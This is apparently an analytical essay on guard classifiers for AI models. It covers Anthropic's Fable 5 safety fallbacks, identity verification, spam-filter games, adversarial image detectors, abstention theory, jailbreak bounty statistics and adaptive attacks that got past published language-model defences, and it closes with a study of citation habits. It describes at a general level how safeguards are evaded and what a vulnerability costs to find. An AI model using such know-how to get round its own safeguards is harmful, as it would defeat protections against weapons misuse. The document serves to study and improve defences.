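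Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for how much of that content it misses. Without one, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better separation and how much from a smaller margin.

Anthropic defends the original filter by saying that the alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a better one. This is a good argument for the many people who never ask about biology, but a weaker one for biologists, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, and Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic's own example shows why it is so hard to separate dangerous requests from legitimate ones. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from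 work on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and any classifier would be likely to flag a description of the early experiments.

By August the fallback had improved. Flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5, which is better than Fable 5 at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, but which Anthropic considers much less capable in biology. This makes it close to an ideal fallback, one as good as the original at everything except the dangerous subject, and a user sent there may lose very little. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that requests for offensive cybersecurity techniques still go to the older Opus 4.8. This is probably because Opus 5 is too good at them, since it has a fallback of its own. As models improve, a developer has to keep an old one in service or find a way to make a new one worse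 at one subject.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes the same arrangement, with a safeguarded version for the public and a restricted Mythos version for a few. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose a weaker model. Otherwise, the conversation moves to Opus and stays there. Users can switch back, but the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the classifier again.

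Anthropic also charges users for requests that its biology, distillation or model-development classifiers stop before any output. The rule is meant to "disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". Attackers can learn from a visible flag, but they have to pay for each wording they test. Honest users also pay for false alarms, which is presumably why the rule covers only the categories with the lowest false positive rates, which don't include cybersecurity.

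OpenAI tried giving users more say. Its help page describes an extra check that can delay replies from some GPT-5.6 models. Users can wait for the result or retry with a faster, less capable model, and this control never switches models without telling them. If the content fails the check, the user sees only a message that it can't be shown.

### Evidence about the person

Every classifier discussed so far judges text written by the user or the model. This is not enough because, as OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out, "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone planning to break into it. Vaughan advises developers to state in their project files that the code is for defending their own systems. This may well reduce false alarms, but an attacker can write the same statement.

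Trusted access adds evidence that is harder to fake. Users who often need risky cyber functions verify their identity, and in return keep capabilities that the monitors would otherwise restrict. The effect on a decision is easiest to see in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm:

$$\text{odds after checking} = \text{odds from the text} \times \frac{P(\text{verified} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{verified} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

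Take the request that is 2% likely to be harmful, which gives odds of 1 to 49. Suppose half of the honest people who send such requests get verified, but only one in a hundred of the dishonest ones does. For a verified user, the odds drop to

$$\frac{1}{49} \times \frac{0.01}{0.5} = \frac{1}{2450}$$

or a probability of about 0.04%. Under the penalties above, the system should now allow the request instead of sending it to the weaker model. The text hasn't changed at all. For a user without verification, the probability rises to about 3.9%, because the honest people who did verify have left the pool. Trusted access therefore makes things slightly worse for a student or hobbyist who can't get approved, or who doesn't want to hand over identity documents to ask about a bug.

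The calculation assumes that verification is as informative about a risky request as about a mild one. That assumption fails if a criminal uses a stolen account or a security professional turns dishonest, so there is good reason to keep monitoring verified users. OpenAI monitors them and can withdraw access from those who repeatedly make harmful requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both built several levels of access for vetted users. In April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, for vetted security workers. Anthropic has one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. It describes its most permissive option, Mythos 5, as the Fable model with the relevant safeguards lifted. At the Fable launch, however, Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Axios that there was no clear timeline for a standard way to apply for Mythos 5.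 Defenders outside the first group of partners could apply to the cybersecurity programme, but for security work Anthropic offered them Opus 4.8 rather than the stronger Mythos 5.

By late November 2026, OpenAI's rules had become quite specific. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a first level of approval, Daybreak Blue, that applies to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and a second, Daybreak Red, that needs separate approval. OpenAI can also suspend an organisation's access to the cyber models while it reviews the organisation's activity, if traffic through the developer interface looks suspicious too often. If the organisation gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend only one of them. Otherwise, everyone at a company could lose access because of one employee's experiments.

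Appeals go to OpenAI's support team, and for some high-risk cases in Codex a person reviews the activity. Unlike the NIST typist, OpenAI's reviewer decides whether the customer may keep making requests, and the original request may never be answered.

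## What changes when users try to defeat the classifier?

Identity checks, account suspensions and charges for blocked requests all exist because some users try to get past the classifier. The third of the six assumptions behind the older techniques is that nobody chooses inputs to cause errors. This was true of the digits on NIST's forms, since even people who wrote illegibly weren't trying to fool the network. Spam filtering gave researchers an early chance to work out what changes when a classifier has an opponent, because spammers do try to fool the filter.

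### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which both the filter and the sender can lose points. Their filter gives every word a score, positive for words more common in spam and negative for words more common in legitimate mail, and flags a message if its total is above a threshold. In the simplest version, the sender gains 20 points when a spam message gets through and loses 1 point for each innocent word added to it. If a message's total is 6 above the threshold and the best available words each lower it by 2, the sender needs to add three words and nets 17 points. The sender gives up only on messages that would take more than about 20 words to disguise.

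They tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list:

| Filter | Sender's strategy | Spam missed | Legitimate email flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Adds words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Swaps in synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Adversary-aware | Swaps in synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter went from catching 80% of spam to catching none. The adversary-aware filter recovered because its design assumes that the sender always picks the easiest disguise. It estimates how likely each message is to be a disguised spam message.

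This filter also raised fewer false alarms, because an undisguised message that looks slightly like spam probably didn't come from a competent spammer. But if a careless spammer sent a message undisguised when they could easily have disguised it, the filter would deliver it, because its design assumes that spammers disguise such messages. The filter could therefore do badly against spammers who don't fit this assumption, even though it does very well against those who do.

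Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the sender knows exactly how the original filter works. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called such perfect knowledge unrealistic, but they also gave efficient methods for an attacker to learn enough about a simple filter to defeat it.

The game also did not settle down when both sides kept adapting. The filter began to treat the sender's disguise words as suspicious, so the sender stopped using them. The filter then started treating them as innocent again, and the sender went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the simulation ran.

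### Can a classifier reject manipulated images?

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An attacker can change an image so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet the classifier gives it the wrong label. Getting classifiers to label such images correctly proved very hard, so many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead, which looked easier. If this had worked, it would have turned Chow's reject option into a security measure. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors and defeated all of them with attacks designed for each one.

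Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial examples is not much easier than classifying them correctly. The distance between two images can be measured, for example, by how much their pixels differ. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ around an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. A classifier has no reject option, so to be robust it must label all of these images correctly.

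Tramèr showed how to turn any detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$. Given an image $\hat{x}$, the new classifier runs the detector. If the detector gives a label, the classifier repeats it. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The proof takes four steps:

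1. Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ into $\hat{x}$, with $d(x, \hat{x}) \le \epsilon/2$. If the detector gives $\hat{x}$ a label, the label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is sure to find something. The original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and the detector accepts $x$.
3. The search may find a different image, $x'$. By the triangle inequality, that image is still close to the original: $d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$.
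4. Within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the detector only ever gives the correct label or rejects. It did not reject $x'$, so the label is correct.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender transmits every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn 000 into 111 or the reverse. The receiver can correct only one, by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer to what arrived.

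The new classifier is useless in practice, because searching every image near $\hat{x}$ would take far too long, but researchers can use it to check claims about detectors. Nobody knows how to make image classifiers much more robust by giving them more computing time, and the evidence suggests that they need more training data instead. Detector results that imply an extremely robust slow classifier are therefore about as believable as a claim to have built an extremely robust fast one.

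Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was supposed to be robust on 75% of images at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier that is robust on 75% of images at 1.45, but the best existing classifier was robust on 30% at that distance. Another detector reportedly withstood changes to handwritten digits that were large enough to replace a 3 with an 8, since they exceeded the typical distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit.

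Most of these results came from testing a detector on a fixed set of existing attacks. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test. Where researchers proved robustness mathematically instead of testing it, the results closely matched Tramèr's theorem. The best classifier was provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images, and a detector was provably robust on 37% at twice the distance. A reject option therefore helps, but it only about doubles the manipulation a system can withstand.

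### Does the proof carry over to prompts?

Tramèr's proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, is such a measure, so the theorem formally applies to prompts. It is not much use there because edit distance fails to capture meaning, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a Korean translation can keep the meaning and share no characters with the original. Researchers have not agreed on a measure that does capture meaning.

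Attackers also have no reason to stay close to any particular prompt. A manipulated photograph of a cat is interesting only if it still looks like a cat, whereas a jailbreak can be any text that produces a harmful reply. Making $\epsilon$ large enough to cover every text doesn't help, because every text would then be a neighbour of some harmful prompt. A robust detector would have to reject every text or call it harmful, even a request for a cake recipe.

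The theorem therefore doesn't show that guard classifiers are futile. Ball and colleagues' impossibility proof does concern prompts, but only for a specially built model. Guards also have an advantage over image detectors, because a second classifier can judge the meaning of a language model's reply, while an image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a detector nothing to inspect. Schwinn and colleagues cite the good results of classifiers that judge replies as a reason for optimism.

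The need to test with adaptive attacks does carry over. Li and Kim's [CLS] results came from attacks that did not target their classifier. Tramèr found the same weakness in most of the image detectors.

### Abstaining with a guarantee

Theorists have found one way for abstention to protect a classifier from inputs of any kind, however far they are from the training data. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, considered an attacker who knows the training data, the trained classifier and the true labels, and who can submit any inputs at all. The defender's advantage is that it sees a whole batch of new inputs, without labels, before deciding which ones to reject. Their method has four steps:

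1. Train an ordinary classifier $h$ on labelled examples.
2. Collect a batch of new inputs, some or all of which the attacker may have chosen.
3. Search for an alternative classifier that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
4. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such alternative remains.

The guarantee holds because the true rule is one of the possible alternatives and agrees with $h$ on the training examples. If $h$ were still mislabelling many of the accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with $h$ on all of those inputs, so the search would have found an alternative and the procedure would not have stopped. The procedure rejects few ordinary inputs because every alternative has to agree with $h$ on the training examples, which are a sample of ordinary inputs.

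The batch is essential because an attacker who finds a single input that $h$ gets wrong can submit it a thousand times, and a classifier that judges inputs one at a time will be wrong every time. In a batch, a thousand near-identical inputs stand out. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues were the first to prove such a guarantee for such a broad range of classifiers, and that they also proved that the unlabelled inputs are necessary.

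The method gives up some accuracy to get this guarantee. Let $n$ be the number of training examples and $d$ the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidate rules is. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ordinary learning has an error rate of about $d/n$ when nobody interferes, while this method guarantees only about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d = 10$ and 100,000 examples, these rates are 0.01% and 1%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better against arbitrary inputs.

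The theorem makes three demands that a chatbot's guard would struggle to meet:

- The true rule must belong to a known set of candidates with a limited VC dimension. For a neural network with billions of weights, $d$ is so large that the bound promises nothing with any realistic amount of data.
- The correct labels must not change between training and use, whereas companies revise their definitions of harm. Anthropic did so for biology in August 2026.
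- The system must be able to wait for a batch, and a chatbot's users expect an answer within seconds.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a platform could meet the last demand by checking the day's images every night and removing those it had wrongly allowed. Anthropic similarly uses batches when it groups misuse flags by customer each night, but the theorem does not cover this method.

The theorem also does not limit how many unusual inputs the system rejects. If 30% of new inputs look nothing like the training data, the system may reject all of them, whether they come from attackers or from honest users writing in a language or about a subject missing from that data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where such uneven rejection would cause harm.

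The method has not worked well on real images so far. Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) report in *Two Heads are Better than One* that it performed poorly with neural networks under strong attacks. They combined batches with a version of Tramèr's construction and reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result. But they did so by returning to small, bounded changes to the input, and jailbreaks are not limited to such changes.

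### What abstaining costs honest users

A system that rejects every input is robust to attack but useless. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) measures this trade-off with two kinds of error. Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier mislabels or rejects. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker can alter so that the classifier accepts them and labels them wrongly. Rejecting a manipulated input counts as a success, which suits safety work because a system has no obligation to answer a jailbreak attempt.

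Their simplest classifier rejects any input within a distance $\gamma$ of the boundary between two labels. Let $F(m)$ be the share of ordinary inputs that are less than $m$ from the boundary, or on the wrong side of it. If the attacker can move an input by up to $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{natural error} = F(\gamma) \qquad\qquad \text{adversarial error} \le F(\epsilon - \gamma)$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 8$, and $F$ is 5%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 50% at distances of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8:

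| Width of the rejected zone, $\gamma$ | Natural error | Adversarial error, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 30% |
| 4 | 15% | 15% |
| 6 | 30% | 8% |

The first widening of the zone adds 3 percentage points of natural error and lowers the limit on adversarial error by 20 points, while the last adds 15 points and lowers the limit by only 7. Laidlaw and Feizi found the same pattern at the start of the curve for a real image classifier, where a narrow zone prevented more errors than it caused. Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 is a wide zone of this kind.

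In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) proved that there is a trade-off between natural error and adversarial error however a system chooses what to reject. Enlarging the rejected region raises the natural error because the system now rejects some ordinary inputs that it used to label correctly. It also lowers the adversarial error because the system now rejects some manipulated inputs that it used to get wrong. The proof assumes two labels, known probability distributions and a fixed boundary between the labels.

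The assumption that the boundary is fixed is important because a developer may reduce both kinds of error by building a better classifier. Laidlaw and Feizi did so by training a network to classify and abstain at the same time.

### Is the field making progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on attacking and defending language models is in a worse state than the work on images, which made little progress in a decade. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which has a large stake in such defences. The paper gives three reasons.

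The problem has become harder to define. An image researcher could specify that no pixel may change by more than 8 levels out of 255 and that an attack succeeds if it produces a wrong label. "Harmful" has no such definition, and an attacker may write anything. Rando and colleagues argue that even an absolute rule, such as never explaining how to build a bomb, doesn't make jailbreaks a simpler problem, because the same knowledge can take so many forms that nobody can check whether a model always follows the rule.

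Defending against deliberate attacks has also become harder. Attackers of image classifiers use calculus to find the most damaging small change to an image, and defenders can run the same calculation to test and train their systems. Text comes in separate tokens, which makes this search inefficient, and skilled people still find jailbreaks that automated methods miss. Defenders therefore can't generate the worst attacks automatically. Some researchers hope to detect harmful behaviour from a model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do. Rando and colleagues point out that similar methods once seemed to detect manipulated images, until someone designed attacks against them.

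Finally, results have become harder to evaluate. Researchers usually have a language model judge whether a reply is harmful. A defence whose filter is much like the judge can score almost perfectly, because both miss the same harmful replies. Companies also update their models without notice, so researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments.

Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions and propose starting with simpler problems. Researchers could test whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Or a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a hidden phrase. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could measure how close each method comes to finding it. Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to use open models whose versions don't change. They concede that progress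 on these simpler problems might not carry over to real systems, which combine several safeguards. Rando and colleagues also recommend formal sub-problems for scientific work, but accept that demonstrations on real products are useful when the danger is clear.

So far, defences have often failed against attacks adapted to them. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 published defences from earlier research that adaptive attacks later bypassed. They doubted that anyone would do the same for language models, because it requires far more resources. In October 2025, however, researchers tested twelve recent language model defences with attacks adapted to each one, and got past most of them.

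### What Anthropic's attackers found

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic, which paid people to attack four versions of its guard. Participants looked for a single strategy that would get Claude to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

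| Guard | Model protected | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Small language model, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a language model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

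Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version, which Anthropic put into production, and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a strategy that got all eight questions answered at half the detail. They had found four against the oldest version, after an average of 27 hours each. Finding none is unusual for an adaptive test. The attackers knew there was a guard, had a financial reason to beat it and could change their approach as often as they liked.

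The vulnerability rate also fell without a rise in false alarms. The production guard refused less of Claude's ordinary traffic than the oldest version did. This is consistent with Al Makdah and colleagues' theorem because Anthropic had changed the classifier and not just its threshold.

The table's ranking of the four guards is uncertain because the counts are so small. If the production guard were no better than the two-stage guard before it, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. If it were no better than the oldest guard, that chance would still be about 12%. Both percentages assume that the attempts are independent, but people build on what they have tried. The guards are also harder to compare because the protected models differed and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties partway through. Language models graded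 the replies, so the counts depend on the kind of judges that Rando and colleagues distrust.

The claim of "no universal jailbreak" also depends on how the term is defined. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on most questions in a subject. The one vulnerability in the production guard worked on at least six of eight questions.

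A rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. The two-stage guard had about the same rate as the exchange classifier, and no participant in the bounty programme found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions about as detailed as an unguarded model's. Expert attackers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the guard, using substantial effort and automated tools, though there had been no sign of this in the bounty results. The launch of Fable 5 likewise exposed it to attackers whom Anthropic hadn't hired, and Amazon researchers soon got around its safeguards.

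The attempts did not all take the same effort. In the last test, they came at an average of 114 an hour, or about one every 30 seconds, so many must have been small variations on the one before. If an attacker had sent twice as many variations without learning anything from them, the guard's failure rate would have halved without any improvement in the guard.

The rate is also an average, and what matters for a nerve agent is whether anyone succeeds at all. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of uncovering a vulnerability, the chance that $N$ independent attempts uncover at least one is

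$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

At the production guard's measured rate, 198,000 attempts have a 63% chance of uncovering at least one vulnerability, and a million attempts have a more than 99% chance. A public product with many millions of users could attract a million attempts before long.

The rate can be used to estimate how much an attack costs. Attackers may give up if that cost is too high, as spammers do when disguising a message costs more than it earns. At an invented price of one cent per attempt, finding a vulnerability would cost about $530 on average for the oldest guard and $1,980 for the production guard. If Anthropic also banned an account after every 100 attempts, and a replacement cost $20, the cost for the production guard would rise to about $41,600. That would discourage most people, though not a government or a well-funded terrorist group. However, only the first attacker has to pay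 this, because anyone who learns of a working jailbreak can use it for almost nothing until Anthropic notices and retrains the guard.

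## Did researchers know they were reusing old ideas?

Many of these problems appeared in spam filters and image classifiers years before anyone attacked a language model's safety mechanisms. An old technique can return because someone reads about it and borrows it, because a researcher moves from the old problem to the new one, or because people facing the same costs and false alarms work it out independently.

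Borrowing usually leaves a citation or a detail unlikely to be invented twice. For example, the name [CLS] would point to BERT even in a paper with no references. When researchers reuse an idea from their own earlier work, their publication lists show the link, though the new paper may not mention it. Rediscovery is the hardest to prove, because it requires showing that the authors didn't know the older work. Signs of it are different vocabulary, no shared authors, and a design that follows from the stated problem. Drafts, emails and interviews would be better evidence than any reference list.

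### What eight papers cite

The table shows whether eight papers cite the origin of the technique they use or resemble. For abstention, the origin is Chow's work or El-Yaniv and Wiener's. Two of the eight, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and *AbstentionBench* (2025), are about models that answer when they should decline.

| Paper | Older technique | Cites the origin? | Older work it does credit |
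|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Kim | Classification token | Yes, BERT | BERT (2018) |
| Kramár and colleagues | Cascade | Yes, Viola and Jones | Viola and Jones (2001) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Cascade | No | Ensembles (2000), probes (2016) |
| Anthropic's first streaming guard | Screening by a classifier | No | Probes (2016) |
| *Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Penalties for errors and abstentions | No | Negative marking in exams |
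| *AbstentionBench* | Selective classification | No | Questions without answers (2018) |
| Jain and colleagues | Reject output, classification token | No | Tags in machine translation (2016) |
| Ball and colleagues | Screening by a filter | Not in the main text | Cryptographic puzzles (1992) |

Only two of the eight papers cite the original source of the technique they reuse. The papers were chosen because they resemble older work, so they are not a representative sample of the field. A missing citation also does not prove that the researchers were unaware of the earlier work, since authors sometimes leave out what they consider common knowledge or cite the later paper where they learned an idea.

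In the clearest case of borrowing, Li and Kim write that BERT inspired their token. They wanted a token used only for classification, like BERT's. A text generator can classify text through a small extra layer on its last token, but that token already has to predict the next word, and they feared that it would do both tasks badly.

Cunningham and colleagues look more like rediscoverers. They present their cascade as a way to reduce the computation their own exchange classifier needs, and they compare it only with recent systems, such as OpenAI's two-stage monitor and HybridLLM and AutoMix, which divide work among language models. They do credit a paper from 2000 for the idea of combining classifiers, so they don't neglect older work in general.

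The way Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers also suggests rediscovery. Viola and Jones trained each stage of their face detector on the false alarms of the stages before it, but Cunningham and colleagues trained both stages on the same kind of data and describe no attempt to train the second on the first one's mistakes. Someone working from the face detector would probably have tried that or explained why not. This is weak evidence, though, because Google's team cited Viola and Jones for a similar design in the same year, so the connection was not obscure, and the idea may have reached Anthropic through the recent papers on language models.

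Jain and colleagues cite a different precedent for their refusal tokens. In 2016, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch controlled the politeness of machine translations by adding a tag to the input. CTRL, a 2019 system, extended this to tags for style and content. In both systems, someone supplies the tag and the model generates text to match it. Jain and colleagues had the model predict the tag itself, which made the model a classifier with a threshold. The result resembles the reject channel on Chow's character reader, but they arrived at it through work on text generation.

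Ball and colleagues mention Llama Guard as an example of a modern filter, but the ideas behind their proof come from cryptography. They cite a 1992 paper by Dwork and Naor on deterring spam with puzzles that make a sender use computing time on each message. Dalvi and colleagues, by contrast, tried to recognise spam. Both approaches were defences against spam, but here the puzzle is used against the classifier, to hide a harmful request from it.

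### When nobody cites a standard method

Jain and colleagues also used a method from the older literature without a citation. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the refusal token's stated probability and how often a refusal occurred. To reduce it, they used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant $\tau$ before converting them to probabilities. With two possible tokens whose scores differ by $d$, the probability of the higher-scoring one is

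$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\tau}}$$

If $d = 4$, then $p$ is 98% at the usual $\tau = 1$ and 88% at $\tau = 2$, so the model becomes less confident without changing its first choice. With $\tau = 2$, the calibration error for whole responses fell from 0.27 to 0.23, and from 0.13 to 0.08 on a version of the measure that adjusts for the model's highest and lowest refusal rates.

Guo and colleagues had recommended temperature scaling for overconfident image classifiers in 2017. Jain and colleagues don't cite that paper, but they almost certainly didn't think they had invented the method, which was a routine tool by 2024. The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for this pattern, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop naming its source. The same may well have happened to Chow's rule, because anyone who has compared two expected costs can derive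 it in a line and may not think of it as having an author.

### How far back do researchers read?

Two studies of citations suggest that the pattern in the table is part of a wider habit. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 71,500 papers on natural language processing. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and only about 17% were more than ten years old. The median age of cited work rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall.

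In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) concluded that growth in the number of publications does not directly drive the fall, although it does make more recent papers available to cite each year. They studied about 240 million papers from 20 fields, published between 1980 and 2023. Many fields had begun to cite younger work, but the drop from the earlier peak was largest in natural language processing, at 12.8%, compared with 5.5% in machine learning.

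None of the 92 references in *AbstentionBench* is more than ten years old, and the oldest dates from 2017. At the average rate in *Forgotten Knowledge*, about 16 would be more than ten years old. This is partly because a paper that tests 20 recent models has to cite them. The search method may also have contributed. To find test questions, the researchers searched a database of papers for "LLM abstention", "LLM abstain" and "LLM uncertainty" (LLM stands for large language model), and found 183 papers with a readable copy. These terms were sensible for finding datasets but were likely to miss older work, because "LLM" was not in use in 1970 and later researchers called the subject "selective classification" or "the reject option". The team also followed references from the papers it found, which could have led it to older work.

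A preference for recent work does not explain why *Why Language Models Hallucinate* omits Chow. About one in six of its references is more than ten years old, close to the average in *Forgotten Knowledge*. The older ones include a 1953 paper on estimating how many species a sample has missed and a 1982 paper on calibration. One of its authors had also already worked on abstention.

### People who worked on both problems

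That author, Adam Kalai, was one of Goldwasser's co-authors in 2020 on the method that protects a classifier by rejecting suspicious inputs in a batch. A year later, he and Varun Kanade wrote *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, in which a classifier receives a fixed penalty for each abstention, as Chow's machine did. So Kalai already knew the idea of penalizing abstention when he turned to language models.

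The 2025 paper presents the idea through exams. The American SAT once deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Setting Kalai's penalty, $t/(1-t)$, equal to $\tfrac{1}{4}$ gives a confidence threshold of $t = 0.2$, exactly the chance that a blind guess is right. With $k$ options, the corresponding rule is

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{1}{k-1} \quad \text{at} \quad t = \frac{1}{k}$$

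Under this penalty for wrong answers, a student who guesses blindly gains nothing on average, but one who can rule out an option should guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that researchers had already studied such penalties for language models. It presents only two variations as its own: stating the threshold in each question's instructions, and adding it to popular benchmarks instead of creating a new specialised one. Knowing about Chow's work would not undermine this modest claim.

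Goldwasser co-wrote Ball and colleagues' impossibility proof. Both the proof and her 2020 work concern what a classifier can guarantee against an attacker who may submit any input, and the proof adds tools from cryptography.

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr came from research on image classifiers, where both had cast doubt on detectors of manipulated images. Carlini later helped develop the GCG attack on language models. Both co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve defences for language models with attacks adapted to each. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

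Carlini and Tramèr, who co-wrote Rando and colleagues' position paper, do not think the field has learned enough from work on images. Their careers suggest that researchers carried the attacks over to language models more readily than the standards for testing defences. A new attack gives a researcher an immediate result, while a stricter test mostly makes the researcher's own defence look worse.

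### Did forgetting have a cost?

Researchers repeatedly failed to test defences with adaptive attacks, so readers got reassuring results that did not hold up. Forgetting earlier work was probably not the main cause. Li and Kim cite a paper by Carlini, Tramèr and others on whether safety-trained models withstand attack, and the paper that introduced GCG, but they still tested their token only with attacks that did not target its classifier.

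Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 guide to evaluating robustness that Carlini wrote with other researchers, many of them also from the image field. They then offered attackers bounties of up to $35,000 to find a way past their guard. The guide alone may not explain this testing, because avoiding the earlier mistake takes more resources than knowing about it. Anthropic had far more money than two academics with three graphics processors, and a product that real attackers would test anyway.

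The answer is similar for the scoring of factual questions. In the 1950s, Chow penalised errors more than rejections. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a scale, and may score an honest "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains made-up information. Adding a test that penalises invention does little if the other nine reward guessing.

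The people who ran the SAT, the GRE and the AP exams knew that plain accuracy rewards guessing, but they still dropped their penalties for wrong answers. Plain accuracy is easier to explain and compare, and it doesn't require agreement on how bad an error is. Benchmark designers had the same reasons to choose it, whether or not they had heard of Chow. Reading Chow would have shown them the drawbacks of that choice, but it would not have settled which penalty to use.

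Forgetting is a more plausible cause of smaller losses, where the old remedy is easy to apply and nobody has a motive to avoid it. One example is training a cascade's second stage on the first stage's false alarms, which Anthropic's production probe steadily produces. This might add little, because the second stage already clears nearly all of them, but an engineer who knew about the face detector would have had a reason to try it.
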